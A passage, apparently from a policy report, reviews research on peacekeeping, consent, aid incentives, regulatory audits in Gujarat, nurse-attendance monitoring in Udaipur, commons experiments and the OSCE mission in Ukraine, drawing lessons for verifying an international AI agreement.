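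Most studies therefore estimate the *hazard*, which is the risk that peace fails in a given period if it has lasted until then. A *hazard ratio* divides the risk in cases with some feature, such as a peacekeeping mission, by the risk in cases without it. A ratio of 1 means the feature makes no difference, 0.5 means it halves the risk, and 2 means it doubles it. For example, a peace with a 10% chance of collapsing each year has a 41% chance of collapsing within five years. A mission with a hazard ratio of 0.5 would cut these risks to 5% and 23%.

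A harder problem is that missions are not sent at random. Suppose there are 100 easy ceasefires, 20% of which would fail without a mission, and 100 hard ones, 60% of which would fail without one. A mission halves the risk in both groups. If the UN sends missions to 80 of the hard cases and 20 of the easy ones, 26 of the 100 ceasefires with a mission will fail, compared with 28 of the 100 without one. The missions will look nearly useless even though they halved the risk. If the UN instead sends missions to 80 of the easy cases and 20 of the hard ones, 14 ceasefires with a mission will fail, compared with 52 without one, and the missions will look much more effective than they are.

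Researchers deal with this by adjusting for things that affect how hard peace is to keep, such as the number of deaths and whether one side won. But they can adjust only for what somebody has measured. The data usually don't include how much each side's leaders wanted peace, which probably affects both whether they accept a mission and whether they go back to war.

### Ceasefires between states

Virginia Page Fortna, a political scientist at Columbia University, wrote several of the best-known studies in this field. In *Scraps of Paper?* (2003), she examined whether the terms of a ceasefire affect how long peace lasts after a war between states. She found that stronger agreements went with more durable peace, after adjusting for the decisiveness of the victory, the war's toll, the relative strength of the two sides and other factors. These adjustments matter because skeptics held that the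 terms merely reflect how likely peace was in the first place. The provisions that mattered included demilitarized zones, explicit guarantees from outside powers, peacekeeping, and joint commissions for settling disputes. She reached the same conclusion about these four measures in *Peace Time*, even for very bitter enemies.

Guarantees raise the penalty for cheating, joint commissions reduce false alarms, and demilitarized zones make a surprise attack slower and easier to see. Peacekeepers mostly supply information, since the traditional kind are unarmed or lightly armed, may use force only to defend themselves, and could not stop an army. Even so, Fortna found in *Interstate Peacekeeping* that peacekeepers made peace last longer after wars between states, other things being equal.

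This fits the theory better than it may appear to, because both sides still have their armies and can punish a violation themselves. The observers only need to make violations more likely to be detected. The weakness, shared by all these studies, is that governments that badly want peace are also more willing to accept demilitarized zones and foreign observers. Adjusting for military strength and casualties does not remove that difference.

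### Civil wars and types of mission

After a civil war, the disarmament that Walter described weakens this threat of retaliation, so one would expect unarmed observers to do badly. Fortna's *Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace?* (2004) examined 115 spells of peace during or after civil wars that had begun after 1944, following each until the same parties went back to war or until the end of 1999. War resumed in 31 of the 74 spells without peacekeepers (42%) and in 16 of the 41 with them (39%). It resumed slightly more often where the UN had sent peacekeepers (43%) than where it had not (40%).

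She then found that peacekeepers went to only 11% of the wars that ended in victory for one side, after which peace tends to be stable, but to more than 60% of those that ended in a treaty and more than 78% of those that ended in an informal truce. The higher figure for truces is surprising, because the UN often says that it wants a peace to keep before it sends anyone. The missions already look better when the comparison leaves out wars with a clear winner. Among the remaining cases after 1989, fighting resumed in 8 of 16 without UN peacekeepers and in 8 of 23 with them.

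With the full set of adjustments, the risk of another war after 1989 was about two-thirds lower where peacekeepers were present (a hazard ratio of 0.32). Over the whole period since 1947 the ratio was 0.68, but that result could easily be due to chance. Fortna puts more weight on the later period because before then peacekeepers had seldom tried to keep civil wars from resuming.

She also divided the missions into four types. Observer missions are small and normally unarmed. Traditional peacekeeping adds lightly armed troops. Multidimensional missions add civilian staff who may monitor elections, train police or run parts of the government for a time. All three depend on consent. Enforcement missions, which operate under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, don't necessarily need consent and are usually larger and better armed. The table gives her figures for the period after 1989. The final column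 gives the range of true values compatible with each estimate, based on a rough calculation from her standard errors.

| Mission | Cases | Wars that resumed | Adjusted hazard ratio | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 9 | 1 (by definition) | |
| Observer | 7 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.02 to 1.8 |
| Traditional | 8 | 3 | 0.14 | 0.02 to 1.1 |
| Multidimensional | 7 | 2 | 0.47 | 0.12 to 1.9 |
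| Enforcement | 12 | 5 | 0.57 | 0.08 to 4.0 |

The data in this table give fair support to the claim that peacekeeping helped after the Cold War, but very little to the claim that observers did better than enforcers. Only the ratio for traditional peacekeeping is statistically significant by itself, and only at the lenient 10% level. Taken together, the four ratios pass a stricter test, since results this strong would appear less than 2% of the time if no type of mission had any effect. The estimate for observers rests on seven cases with one failure, and a second failure would have changed it a good deal.

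The calculation also understates the effect of missions that succeed and leave. It counts a mission only while it is present, so a peace that lasts after the peacekeepers leave counts as evidence that they were not needed. When Fortna gave missions credit for the later years as well, the ratio for peacekeeping of any type fell from 0.32 to 0.16. The ratio fell to 0.06 for observers and 0.27 for enforcement. Missing data probably also make peacekeeping look less effective than it was. A truce that collapses within weeks is easier to overlook if no foreigners were there to see it, so the data are likely to omit failures from the group without peacekeepers.

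Over the whole period since 1947, enforcement missions have a hazard ratio of 1.88, which would mean that the risk of war nearly doubles while they are in place. This figure is not statistically significant either. It differs from the ratio of 0.57 for the shorter period mostly because the comparison group changed. Twelve of the 13 enforcement missions in the longer period are also in the shorter one, but the longer period adds 53 Cold War cases without peacekeepers, many of them followed by decades without another war.

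Enforcement missions also went to different kinds of wars. All of them went to conflicts with at least three factions, and they went somewhat more often to the deadliest wars, after which peace was harder to keep. The number of factions probably did not make them less effective, because Fortna found no sign that wars with many factions were more likely to resume. But no enforcement mission went to a two-sided war, so there is no data on how one would do there. And since many Chapter VII missions have the host's consent, comparing enforcement missions with other types only roughly compares missions without consent to missions with it.

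Other researchers have reached different conclusions from much the same wars. Michael Doyle and Nicholas Sambanis, whose data Fortna adapted, found that multidimensional missions helped and traditional peacekeeping had no effect, whereas Fortna found traditional peacekeeping to be about the most effective type. They asked whether peace was holding two years after the war, while she measured how long it lasted. Amitabh Dubey used their data with methods closer to hers and found no significant effect of peacekeeping. Studying more cases has not resolved the disagreement. *Why Peace Endures* (Caplan and Hoeffler 2017) examined 205 periods of peace since 1990 and concluded that statistics do not explain very well why peace lasts. The main pattern it found was that negotiated settlements break down more often than military victories.

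### Full, restricted and partial consent

The division into mission types treats consent as something a mission either has or lacks, but Yuen recorded the terms on which the parties gave it. She used agreement texts, reports by the UN Secretary-General and histories of the conflicts to code ceasefires that lasted at least a month between 1947 and 2011, and her analysis covers 172 of them. She coded consent as partial if at least one important party refused to have peacekeepers. She coded it as restricted if every party agreed but at least one limited the mission's tasks, the areas it could enter, or the number or origin of its troops, and as unrestricted if every party agreed without such limits. She recorded no consent if no one raised the subject or every party refused.

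A party that plans to use a ceasefire to regroup has a clear motive for restricting a mission, since it does not want its actions verified. A party that wants peace but distrusts its opponent may also seek restrictions. Complying with an agreement can mean disarming or withdrawing from a strong position, which puts the party that complied most faithfully in the most danger if the other side attacks. Such a party may also doubt that the peacekeepers would protect it. Rwanda's rebels sought limits on the UN mission there partly because they did not trust the UN, which ended up sending fewer than half the promised troops. An outsider who sees only the restrictions cannot tell which motive produced them, but Yuen expected them to be a bad sign in either case.

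Her model predicts the probability that fighting resumes within two years of the ceasefire or, if there was a mission, within two years of its departure. These are the predictions for ceasefires that came with a treaty:

| Type of consent | No consent given | Consent, but no mission came | Consent and a mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial | 12% | 83% | 82% |
| Restricted | 9% | 92% | 67% |
| Unrestricted | 37% | 94% | 32% |

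According to these figures, a mission makes almost no difference if one of the parties has refused it, some difference if consent is restricted, and a very large difference if everyone has agreed without conditions. The results are worse for truces, where the parties had stopped fighting without settling anything. For these, the model predicts a 99% failure rate without a mission, whatever the type of consent, and a 74% failure rate with a mission and unrestricted consent.

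The last row is also surprising, because ceasefires with unrestricted consent do about as well as those with none when there is a mission, and far worse without one. They should do better if consent separates sincere parties from bluffers, as in the model of Fortna and Martin. Yuen infers that parties ask for peacekeepers when they expect trouble. If the parties never mention a mission, they may not need one. In Sierra Leone, for instance, the warring parties requested international monitors in their 1996 agreement, but none arrived until after the agreement had failed.

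The exact percentages, though, are not very reliable. A treaty without consent to a mission is the same situation in all three rows, yet its predicted failure rate ranges from 9% to 37%. These estimates differ because Yuen estimated each row separately, comparing ceasefires that had one type of consent with those that had none. The three samples contain 106, 119 and 125 cases. If the same ceasefires without consent appear in each, only about 17 ceasefires had partial consent, 30 had restricted consent and 36 had unrestricted consent. Even fewer in each group never received a mission, and the figures of 83%, 92% and 94% depend on those cases.

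She accounts for the parties' expectations about the peace when they give or refuse consent, but she makes no similar adjustment for whether a mission arrives. If the UN tends to stay away from ceasefires that it expects to collapse, part of the gap between 94% and 32% is due to the UN's accurate forecasts rather than to the peacekeepers' work.

Even the adjustment for consent depends on a debatable assumption. Separating the effect of consent from that of the expectations behind it requires a factor that affects whether war resumes only through consent. Yuen uses how differently the five permanent members of the Security Council vote at the UN. When they vote alike, they can more easily agree on a mission, which gives the parties something to consent to. But permanent members that vote differently might also arm opposite sides in a civil war, which would affect the peace directly.

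The output also suggests that the model had too few cases to separate the effect of consent from the effects of unmeasured influences. The model estimates the correlation between unmeasured influences on consent and unmeasured influences on failure. For partial and restricted consent, the estimate is −1, the lowest possible value. A less likely explanation is that the estimate is accurate, which would mean that everything unmeasured that made parties more willing to consent also made their peace more secure, while consent itself made it much less secure.

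Some results also change with the time limit. When Yuen extended the period from two years to ten, missions with only partial consent appeared to help after all. She suspects this may be due to small changes in a small group. Her text and table give different risks of failure for a truce with restricted consent and a mission. In the text, the mission lowers a 99% risk by two points, but the table gives a risk of 69%.

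It's safer to rely on the direction of the results. Over two years, missions made the most difference where nobody had restricted them, and consent without a mission did not protect the peace. Yuen also argues that haggling over a mission's terms reveals how committed the parties are, so she suggests that when they insist on tight limits, the UN might do better to delay the mission and first try to make peace more attractive to them. Her data do not cover later withdrawals of consent, but she notes that these nearly always lead to renewed violence.

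### Aid as an inducement to consent

In the draft paper *The Role of Foreign Aid in Procuring and Sustaining Civil War Party Consent to Peacekeeping*, Karreth, Passmore and Tir (2021) argue that the prospect of foreign aid can persuade a government to admit peacekeepers on generous terms. Donors release aid in instalments and can withhold the rest if the government breaks its commitments. This should also reassure rebels who fear an attack once they have disarmed, because the government would then have money to lose. In the terms of the theory, aid raises both the value of the agreement and the penalty for breaking it.

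They used Yuen's data on consent in up to 163 conflicts. The parties gave unrestricted consent in 42 of them. Unrestricted consent was roughly 40 to 50% more likely in countries that had received two standard deviations more aid before the ceasefire. The pattern held when they looked only at the years after 1990, whether or not they included missions under Chapter VII, and after they adjusted for national income, the size of the government's army and how the country voted at the UN.

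But past aid is an indirect measure of an incentive. Few donors told a government that its aid depended on admitting peacekeepers. Karreth and colleagues reason that a country with a record of receiving aid has grounds to expect more once the fighting stops, and that donors' rules usually keep projects from continuing amid violence. Both points are plausible, but governments on good terms with foreign donors may also be more relaxed about foreign soldiers for other reasons. Indonesia, one of their main examples, received a great deal of aid and gave unrestricted consent to missions in East Timor. Yet despite the aid, it refused from the outset to have peacekeepers in its conflict in Aceh, because the mission in East Timor had ended with the loss of the territory.

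Paying parties to consent could also make their consent less informative. Once aid offsets the drawbacks of accepting a mission, a party that plans to keep fighting has the same reason to accept as one that wants peace. Aid that depends on later conduct avoids this problem better than a payment for accepting. Karreth and colleagues cite Yuen for the view that full consent is crucial to lasting peace. In her results, however, full consent helped only if a mission followed, and even then it only lowered the risk to about the level of ceasefires that had never involved consent.

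They did plan to test whether aid maintains consent during a mission, but in 2021 they were still collecting the data. This question matters more to anyone designing a monitor, because governments more often end consent through small, deniable steps than through open expulsion. They delay visas for senior staff, block supplies or stop protecting the mission's people and property. Chad's government accepted a UN mission in 2007 because it believed the mission would strengthen the state against its opponents. It found that the mission did not, and the peacekeepers were gone by the end of 2010.

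### Troop numbers and conditional incentives

Fortna's results suggest that lightly armed missions can keep the peace in civil wars, but they don't show how. Two later studies of UN missions offer explanations that are hard to reconcile. Hultman, Kathman and Shannon (2016), in *United Nations Peacekeeping Dynamics and the Duration of Post-Civil Conflict Peace*, counted each mission's personnel by type. Civil war was less likely to return when the UN deployed more soldiers, while other kinds of personnel had no such effect. They conclude that peacekeeping works because troops can defend the peace, so neither side needs to fear that the other will cheat. This explanation is close to Walter's argument about guarantors.

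Matanock and Lichtenheld (2022), in *How Does International Intervention Work to Secure Peace Settlements After Civil Conflicts?*, disagree. They studied UN-led missions between 1989 and 2012 and separated military coercion from conditional incentives, which earlier studies had tended to combine. For coercion, they considered whether the UN had authorized a mission to use it. The incentives could be political, economic or legal, and because nobody had recorded them systematically, Matanock and Lichtenheld assembled new data.

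They found that missions seldom used military coercion and did not need it. Missions with conditional incentives were consistently associated with a lower risk of renewed war, whether or not they also had authority to use force. The rare use of force would not by itself show that force was unnecessary, because a threat can work without being carried out. But missions with no authority to use force could not have relied on their own threat of it. Someone outside the mission, such as a neighboring state or a great power with troops nearby, might still have supplied the threat, and the mission's formal authorization would not show this.

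Matanock and Lichtenheld adjust for observed differences between conflicts, but outsiders may prefer to offer benefits to parties that already seem likely to comply. If so, incentives would be associated with success partly because they went to the more promising cases. The finding that coercion is not necessary also leaves open whether it helps. Missions might succeed with incentives alone in most places but still need troops where one faction has no use for aid or recognition.

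The disagreement with Hultman and colleagues may be smaller than it looks, because larger troop numbers could be linked to lasting peace in several ways, and only the first involves coercion. A large force can stop more attacks. It can also patrol more roads, which improves monitoring. And because troops are expensive, a large deployment is evidence to the parties that the countries behind it care about the outcome, which makes it more credible that those countries would cut off aid after a violation. The monitoring explanation does not easily account for the absence of an effect for other personnel, since additional unarmed observers should also have helped if information were the main factor.

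That result also conflicts with Fortna's low ratio for observer missions, but the two studies tested different things. Fortna compared seven conflicts that had observer missions with conflicts that had no peacekeepers. Hultman and colleagues examined what happens as the number of each kind of personnel rises. A small group of observers might help by being present, while doubling the group might add little. It is just as possible that the seven observer missions went to places where unarmed people could work safely because the war was really over.

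Hinkkainen Elliot, Polo and Reyes analyzed monthly data on African conflicts from 1989 to 2009 and found that large deployments of UN soldiers were not enough to get the parties to negotiate, even when they reduced the fighting. Much depended on the rebels' tactics. A force that can limit violence may therefore have to stay a long time, and it would need the host's consent throughout.

For her doctoral dissertation, *Externalities of Consent*, Villa (2021) built a database of where peacekeepers were stationed within each country. She argues that because missions need the host government's continued consent, political pressure biases their conduct, and outsiders are wrong to think of them as neutral. If she is right, the other datasets may miss this bias, because a mission's mandate and total number of troops can be the same whether it patrols the whole country or avoids the districts where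 the government's own forces are committing violations.

There is less statistical evidence on the backing of powerful states than on force or aid. The most direct evidence is Fortna's finding on explicit guarantees, which concerns wars between states. Yuen included measures of whether a major power had taken part in the civil war and of how close the country's UN voting was to that of the nearest and the most distant permanent members of the Security Council. None of these measures clearly predicted whether fighting would resume within two years. But a major power that took part in a war often supported one side, which is different from being ready to punish whichever side a monitor finds in breach.

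All the civil war studies offer very little evidence about strong hosts, because strong hosts rarely let monitors in. Fortna found that peacekeepers, especially those who depend on consent, were much less likely to go to countries with large armies. Nigeria, Mexico, India and the Philippines all resisted peacekeeping in their own civil wars while taking part in missions elsewhere. Iraq was the only country in her data that received peacekeepers despite having a larger army than the average for states with civil wars, and its mission was one of enforcement. Even considerable aid did not lead Russia in Chechnya, India in the 1990s or Turkey in its Kurdish areas to give unrestricted consent, and these are the cases that fit the argument of Karreth and colleagues worst.

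So the evidence that incentives can replace force comes from countries that needed something outsiders could withhold. The United States and China, as parties to an AI agreement, would be more like the governments that refused. Studies of ceasefires between states are a closer parallel in one respect, because each side kept its own means of retaliation and monitors who could not enforce anything still seem to have helped.

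## Experiments on inspection with and without penalties

Governments won't let researchers assign peacekeepers to ceasefires at random, so studies of missions can't fully separate a mission's effects from the reasons it was sent. Factories and clinics are easier to study. A regulator can change the rules for a randomly chosen half of its plants and leave the rest alone. If the two halves then differ by more than chance would explain, the new rules are the likely cause. Researchers can also change how often inspectors visit while keeping penalties the same, or observe what happens when penalties stop but monitoring continues.

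### Auditors who work for the plants they audit

The pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat oversees about 20,000 plants and relies partly on private auditors. A 1996 order of the state's High Court requires the most polluting plants to hire an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures emissions and reports to the regulator. The plant chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who reports violations may lose the client. AI companies likewise choose many of their outside evaluators. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, would have cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently reporting measurements they had not taken.

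The researchers and the regulator ran a two-year experiment on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers picked the auditor at random and paid a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from technical colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

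Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, while the engineers found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to pass without looking suspiciously clean. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings falsely showed compliance. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

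Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The reduction was mostly in water pollution and came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to how the regulator used its penalties. It seldom threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity for a small violation, so an honest report was dangerous only to a very dirty plant. Plants at up to one and a half times the limit drew one of these responses less than 10% of the time, compared with more than 70% for plants at over ten times the limit.

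The size of the reduction is less certain than the change in reporting. It depends partly on a few plants with extremely high readings under the old system, and capping the top 1% of readings shrinks the estimate to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues think these readings were genuine because the plants had long records of violations. The researchers changed several things at once, so they can't say how much each change contributed, though reported pollution jumped when they began paying for accuracy. Two years may have been too short for the engineers to start colluding with the auditors they checked.

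The result is consistent with Tsebelis's claim that reducing violations requires changing the inspector's payoffs rather than the violator's, but it doesn't favor his model over its rivals. The official penalties for plants stayed the same, the auditors gained a reason to be honest, and the worst pollution fell. The simpler deterrence condition also predicts this, since honest auditors make detection more likely.

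### More inspections with the same penalties

The same researchers also tested whether more government inspections of plants in Gujarat would improve compliance. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with the regulator to double the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of plants. They required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random and left the penalties unchanged. Compliance rose only slightly.

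The inspectors did what the experiment asked of them. In a 2014 version of the paper, Duflo and colleagues reported that plants in the treatment group were more than twice as likely as the others to receive a visit and a citation for breaking the rules. But the regulator was no more likely to find extreme polluters, with emissions at five times the limit, and it largely reserved costly penalties for these plants. In the same version, Duflo and colleagues estimated that the average inspection in the treatment group cost a plant about half as much as one in the control group.

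The regulator already had some idea of where the extreme polluters were. When it could choose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and might visit those it expected to be the dirtiest ten times. Duflo and colleagues calculate that the inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections would have. This figure comes from simulations with a model fitted to the experiment, so it's less certain than the finding that the extra visits achieved little. They also found that the regulator's information about pollution was poor and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

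In terms of the deterrence condition, the extra visits mostly raised the probability of detection, p, at plants where the penalty, L, was close to zero, so doubling p would deter very little. This also qualifies the case for fixing the number of inspections in a treaty. A quota stops inspectors from slackening when compliance looks good, but if the sites are chosen at random, most visits may go to parties that have few violations to find or face only small penalties. A treaty could avoid this by fixing the total and letting the inspectors choose the sites.

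### When officials stop applying the penalties

In Gujarat the penalties were uneven but real. An experiment in the neighboring state of Rajasthan came closer to showing what happens when a monitor loses its backing. A survey in Udaipur district in 2002 and 2003 found that village health centers were closed 56% of the time, mostly because the nurse hadn't come to work. The district administration then agreed to let Seva Mandir, a local charity, monitor the nurses' attendance. Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster (2008) evaluated the scheme in *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse*.

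Each monitored nurse had to stamp a register three times a day with a tamper-proof machine that printed the date and time. Seva Mandir collected the registers every month and sent a record of absences to the health administration, which paid the nurses. A nurse who missed more than half of the monitored days in a month was to lose pay for each absence. If she did so for a second month, the administration was to suspend her. Seva Mandir could impose neither penalty, so in the terms used for peace missions, it had no intervention capacity and depended entirely on the administration's backing.

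The main experiment covered health centers with a single nurse. Banerjee and colleagues randomly chose 33 for monitoring on Mondays and left 39 as controls, then measured attendance through unannounced visits:

| Period | Monitored nurses present | Other nurses present |
|---|---|---|
| May to October 2006 | 59% | 30% |
| November 2006 to June 2007 | 43% | 43% |

By July 2007 only about a quarter of the monitored nurses were at work on Mondays, a slightly smaller share than in the control group. A second experiment, at centers with two nurses, monitored the newer nurse three days a week. The effect there lasted longer, but it too had nearly vanished by the following summer.

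The registers show how the scheme failed. As attendance fell, they recorded more "exempt days", on which nurses were supposedly working elsewhere, and more days on which the machine was out of order, but no more absences. Some of the machines looked as if they had been thrown at a wall. A nurse with a broken machine did not have to stamp until it was replaced, and she could delay the replacement by staying away from the center.

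The exemptions mattered more to the question of whether the administration backed the scheme, because only the nurses' supervisors could approve them. Official meetings had not become more frequent, but nurses increasingly claimed to be doing surveys or immunizations in the field, where nobody could check. Excuses that the head of the district health administration had ruled out reappeared in the registers. Seva Mandir sent him data and graphs showing the rise in exempt days, but the scheme continued to deteriorate. Since the penalties applied only to unexcused absences, the administration punished very few nurses in the later months.

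Banerjee and colleagues suggest that the health officials had little choice but to accept the scheme, because the idea came from the head of the district. The nurses then put pressure on them. Cancelling a rule that only required nurses to come to work half the time would have been embarrassing, so it was easier to keep the rule and excuse the absences. Patients did not press the officials to enforce it. Even when the nurses were coming to work, the number of patients who came to see them did not rise.

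This is the clearest experimental evidence about what happens when monitoring loses official backing, because Seva Mandir went on monitoring and the penalties remained official policy while the administration stopped applying them. But only the monitoring was randomly assigned, so the link between the exemptions and the collapse rests on timing and on the registers. The exemptions also don't explain all of the narrowing in the gap between the groups. Attendance among the monitored nurses fell by 16 points, but attendance in the control group rose by 13, which accounts for almost half of the narrowing. The early figures for the control group are also shaky, since the unannounced visits there began only in September 2006.

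Seva Mandir had used a similar method in its own schools, where 40% of teachers were absent. It monitored attendance strictly and tied teachers' pay to it, which halved the absences. Banerjee and colleagues describe that scheme as much more sustained than the one for nurses. The most likely reason is that Seva Mandir both monitored and employed the teachers, so nobody else could excuse them. The comparison is only suggestive, since nurses in permanent government posts may be harder to discipline than informal teachers.

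A later attendance scheme in health centers ran into similar trouble. According to *Deal with the Devil* (2014), a presentation of the results, the officials in charge expected doctors to be present only half the time and ignored attendance when they ranked their staff. The scheme was hard to carry out and sustain even though the government had proposed it. J-PAL's *Incentives for Nurses in the Public Health Care System in Udaipur, India*, a summary by the research center behind the nurse experiment, concludes that supervisors with any discretion over incentives will quickly undermine them. But Gujarat's regulator also had discretion and used it to pursue the worst polluters. The outcome seems to depend on whether the officials want the rule to work, which is hard to tell from their initial agreement to a monitor.

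### Talking and fining in the laboratory

Parties to an agreement often have no regulator and must restrain one another. In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) studied this situation in laboratory groups that shared a resource. In each round, every player divided tokens between the shared resource and an outside investment with a fixed return. The resource gave high returns if the group used it lightly, but each player gained by using more than a fair share, and returns collapsed if everyone did so.

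*Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom 1998) summarizes the results of the series. In some groups, players discussed what to do before each round, then made their choices privately. Afterwards they learned how much the group had used in total, but not how much each player had used, so they could detect a violation but not identify who was responsible. In other groups, players saw what each person had done and could pay between 5 and 20 cents to fine someone between 10 and 80 cents. In a third set of groups, players had one discussion and could then fine each other. The table shows average earnings as a share of the maximum possible when each player had 25 tokens a round.

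| Rules | Before fees and fines | After fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| No discussion or fines | −3% | −3% |
| Discussion before each round | 62% | 62% |
| Fines only | 39% | gain wiped out |
| One discussion, then fines | 85% | 69% |

Most players kept the promises they made in discussion, although standard game theory predicts that discussion will change nothing because nobody can enforce the promises. Those who broke their promises tended to return to the agreed level after the others had scolded the unknown culprit. With fines alone, players often paid to punish heavy users, which the theory also predicts they will not do. But some who had been fined retaliated against light users, whom they suspected of having fined them. These players had also never agreed on a limit, so those who were fined probably learned little about what the others expected.

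Players also broke their promises more often when the temptation was larger. When players had only 10 tokens each, they could do less damage, and those in groups that talked broke their promises 5% of the time and earned nearly the maximum. With 25 tokens, the rate rose to 13%. This fits the argument of Downs, Rocke and Barsoom that good compliance with an undemanding agreement is little evidence of how well parties would comply with a demanding one.

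Ostrom and her colleagues also let six experienced groups decide whether to have fines and how large to make them. The four groups that adopted fines earned 93% of the maximum, while the two that did not earned 56%. Players in the groups with fines broke their agreement 4% of the time, while players in the other two overused the resource 42% of the time. But because the groups made this choice themselves, the more cooperative ones may have been more willing to adopt fines. The studies of ceasefires have the same selection problem.

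Later experiments support the finding about discussion more firmly than the finding about fines. Cason and Gangadharan (2016), in *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, found that letting players punish one another did not increase cooperation, whether or not they could also talk. Talking helped a great deal, and they concluded that it made punishment unnecessary. Their result casts doubt on the 85% in the table, but less on the 69% that remained after costs, which is only slightly better than the 62% for discussion alone. *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010), a press release about a study by Ostrom and others, reports that communication worked better than penalties when players moved figures around a screen to harvest tokens. Researchers have since run such experiments outside universities, and Mestelman (2014), in *Appropriate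 from a Common Pool Resource*, notes that some participants earn their living from shared resources.

### Subjects who live under a state

The plants in Gujarat could not dismiss the regulator. Industry had sued to abolish the audits, arguing in part that the regulator never followed them up, but the High Court refused. A plant that filed no audit risked closure, although around 30% of the plants in the experiment filed none in a given year. The nurses worked for the government that was supposed to dock their pay. In the laboratory, the experimenters set the rules and deducted fines from the players' earnings.

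A sovereign state can leave a treaty or expel its inspectors, and no higher authority can cut off its electricity. The reduction in pollution in Gujarat is therefore weak evidence that honest reports would restrain a powerful government. The failure in Udaipur probably applies better to states, because a state has more ways than a nurse to evade a monitor with no backing. A powerful state in some respects resembles the health administration more than the nurses, since it can accept the monitor and keep the rules on paper but decline to apply them to itself.

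Unlike the clinics' patients, states can often retaliate. Members of the laboratory groups could too, and they kept most of their promises without a higher authority to enforce the agreement. But a player who broke a promise gained a little money in one round and faced the same people on equal terms in the next, so no one could gain a decisive advantage by cheating once.

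## Case histories of ceasefire monitors: Ukraine, Sinai and Kosovo

Monitors in eastern Ukraine had to report on Russia, a great power that could end their mission with a single vote. The Special Monitoring Mission to Ukraine belonged to the OSCE, which takes decisions by consensus among 57 participating states, including Russia and Ukraine. The mission began in March 2014 and worked until Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. From 2016 to 2021 it recorded over 1.5 million ceasefire violations, or about 700 a day.

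### A mission designed before the war

In *Presence without Power*, Friedrich and Mackiewicz (2025) draw on earlier research and nine interviews with former staff and officials to trace many of the mission's troubles to its origins. The OSCE approved the mission three days after Russia formally annexed Crimea, before fighting began in the Donbas, Ukraine's easternmost region. The monitors were unarmed civilians with a mandate to reduce tensions by gathering information, reporting and encouraging dialogue. They later took on the job of checking a ceasefire, but the participating states never rewrote the mandate to suit it, mainly because they feared that they could not get all 57 to agree on a new one.

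The ceasefire came from the Minsk agreements of September 2014 and February 2015, which France, Germany, Russia and Ukraine negotiated while Ukraine was under heavy pressure on the battlefield. Russia denied any direct part in the war and said the forces it backed in Donetsk and Luhansk were solely responsible. This let it bargain as one of the four governments and pose as a mediator in the separate contact group whose members signed the agreements.

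The agreements defined neither a ceasefire violation nor the exact line between the two sides. Monitors had to check that both sides had withdrawn their heavy weapons, but nobody had settled where the withdrawal should start. Vague wording may have been the only way to get signatures in 2014 and 2015, but it let each side claim that it was complying and the other was not.

The monitors could establish the facts of an incident, but they did not say which side had violated the ceasefire. Verjee and Sticher, in *How to monitor a new ceasefire in Ukraine*, blame this partly on the mission's weak mandate and partly on its need for Russia's approval to continue. Readers could sometimes infer from the reports who had fired, but governments could read them selectively. Western states mostly condemned the separatists, while Russia and its allies pointed to Ukrainian violations. Verjee and Sticher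 think criticism from a violator's own supporters would have carried more weight, but it was rare.

The mission was entitled to go anywhere in Ukraine, but the separatists often obstructed its patrols, and Crimea was off limits. The monitors therefore saw more on the government's side of the line, so the totals partly reflect where they were able to look. Monitoring was even weaker along the border with Russia. The first Minsk agreement provided for monitoring it, but the second did not. A separate OSCE mission watched two crossings until 2021, with severely restricted access. Satellite images showed some of the other traffic, but about 400 kilometres of the border remained under Russia's sole control, and Ukraine could not stop troops or weapons from crossing it.

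The agreements set out no consequences for violators. The participating states could at least agree to send more people, and the mission grew to over 1,300 staff, including almost 700 monitors from 44 countries. Friedrich and Mackiewicz think this let governments feel they were acting, although everyone involved knew extra monitors could not stop the violence. The monitors also had to be careful, because governments became less willing to accept risk after a member of the mission died in April 2017. Further deaths might have ended a civilian operation.

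The mission had better equipment than any earlier ceasefire monitor, including long-range drones, fixed cameras and acoustic sensors. The drones let it observe at night and in places its patrols could not reach. Yet Verjee (2025), in *The processes, practices, and consequences of international ceasefire monitoring*, reports that this technology had little effect on how the parties behaved. The extra factory inspections in Gujarat failed in much the same way, because they made detection more likely where the penalty for a violation was almost nothing.

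The 2022 invasion ended the mission's work. Its evacuation was chaotic, Russian shelling killed a local employee in Kharkiv, and several Ukrainian staff were detained in occupied areas. Russia then voted against extending the mandate.

### Were sanctions the missing piece?

Friedrich and Mackiewicz call the lack of an agreed sanctions mechanism the most dramatic flaw in the ceasefire's design. They suggest that a future agreement could reimpose sanctions on Russia automatically once violations pass an agreed threshold. The drones' failure partly supports their argument, since better detection alone wasn't enough.

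But Russia was already under sanctions. In March 2015 the leaders of the European Union tied their main economic sanctions to the complete implementation of the Minsk agreements, and the EU renewed them every six months. Russia could earn relief only if the whole agreement was carried out, including political steps that Ukraine had to take and strongly disliked. The sanctions did not rise or fall with the amount of shelling, so they gave Russia no reason to behave better in any given month.

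A penalty tied to the monitors' findings would have corrected this, but counting violations against a threshold would first have required defining and attributing them, and both of those steps were missing too.

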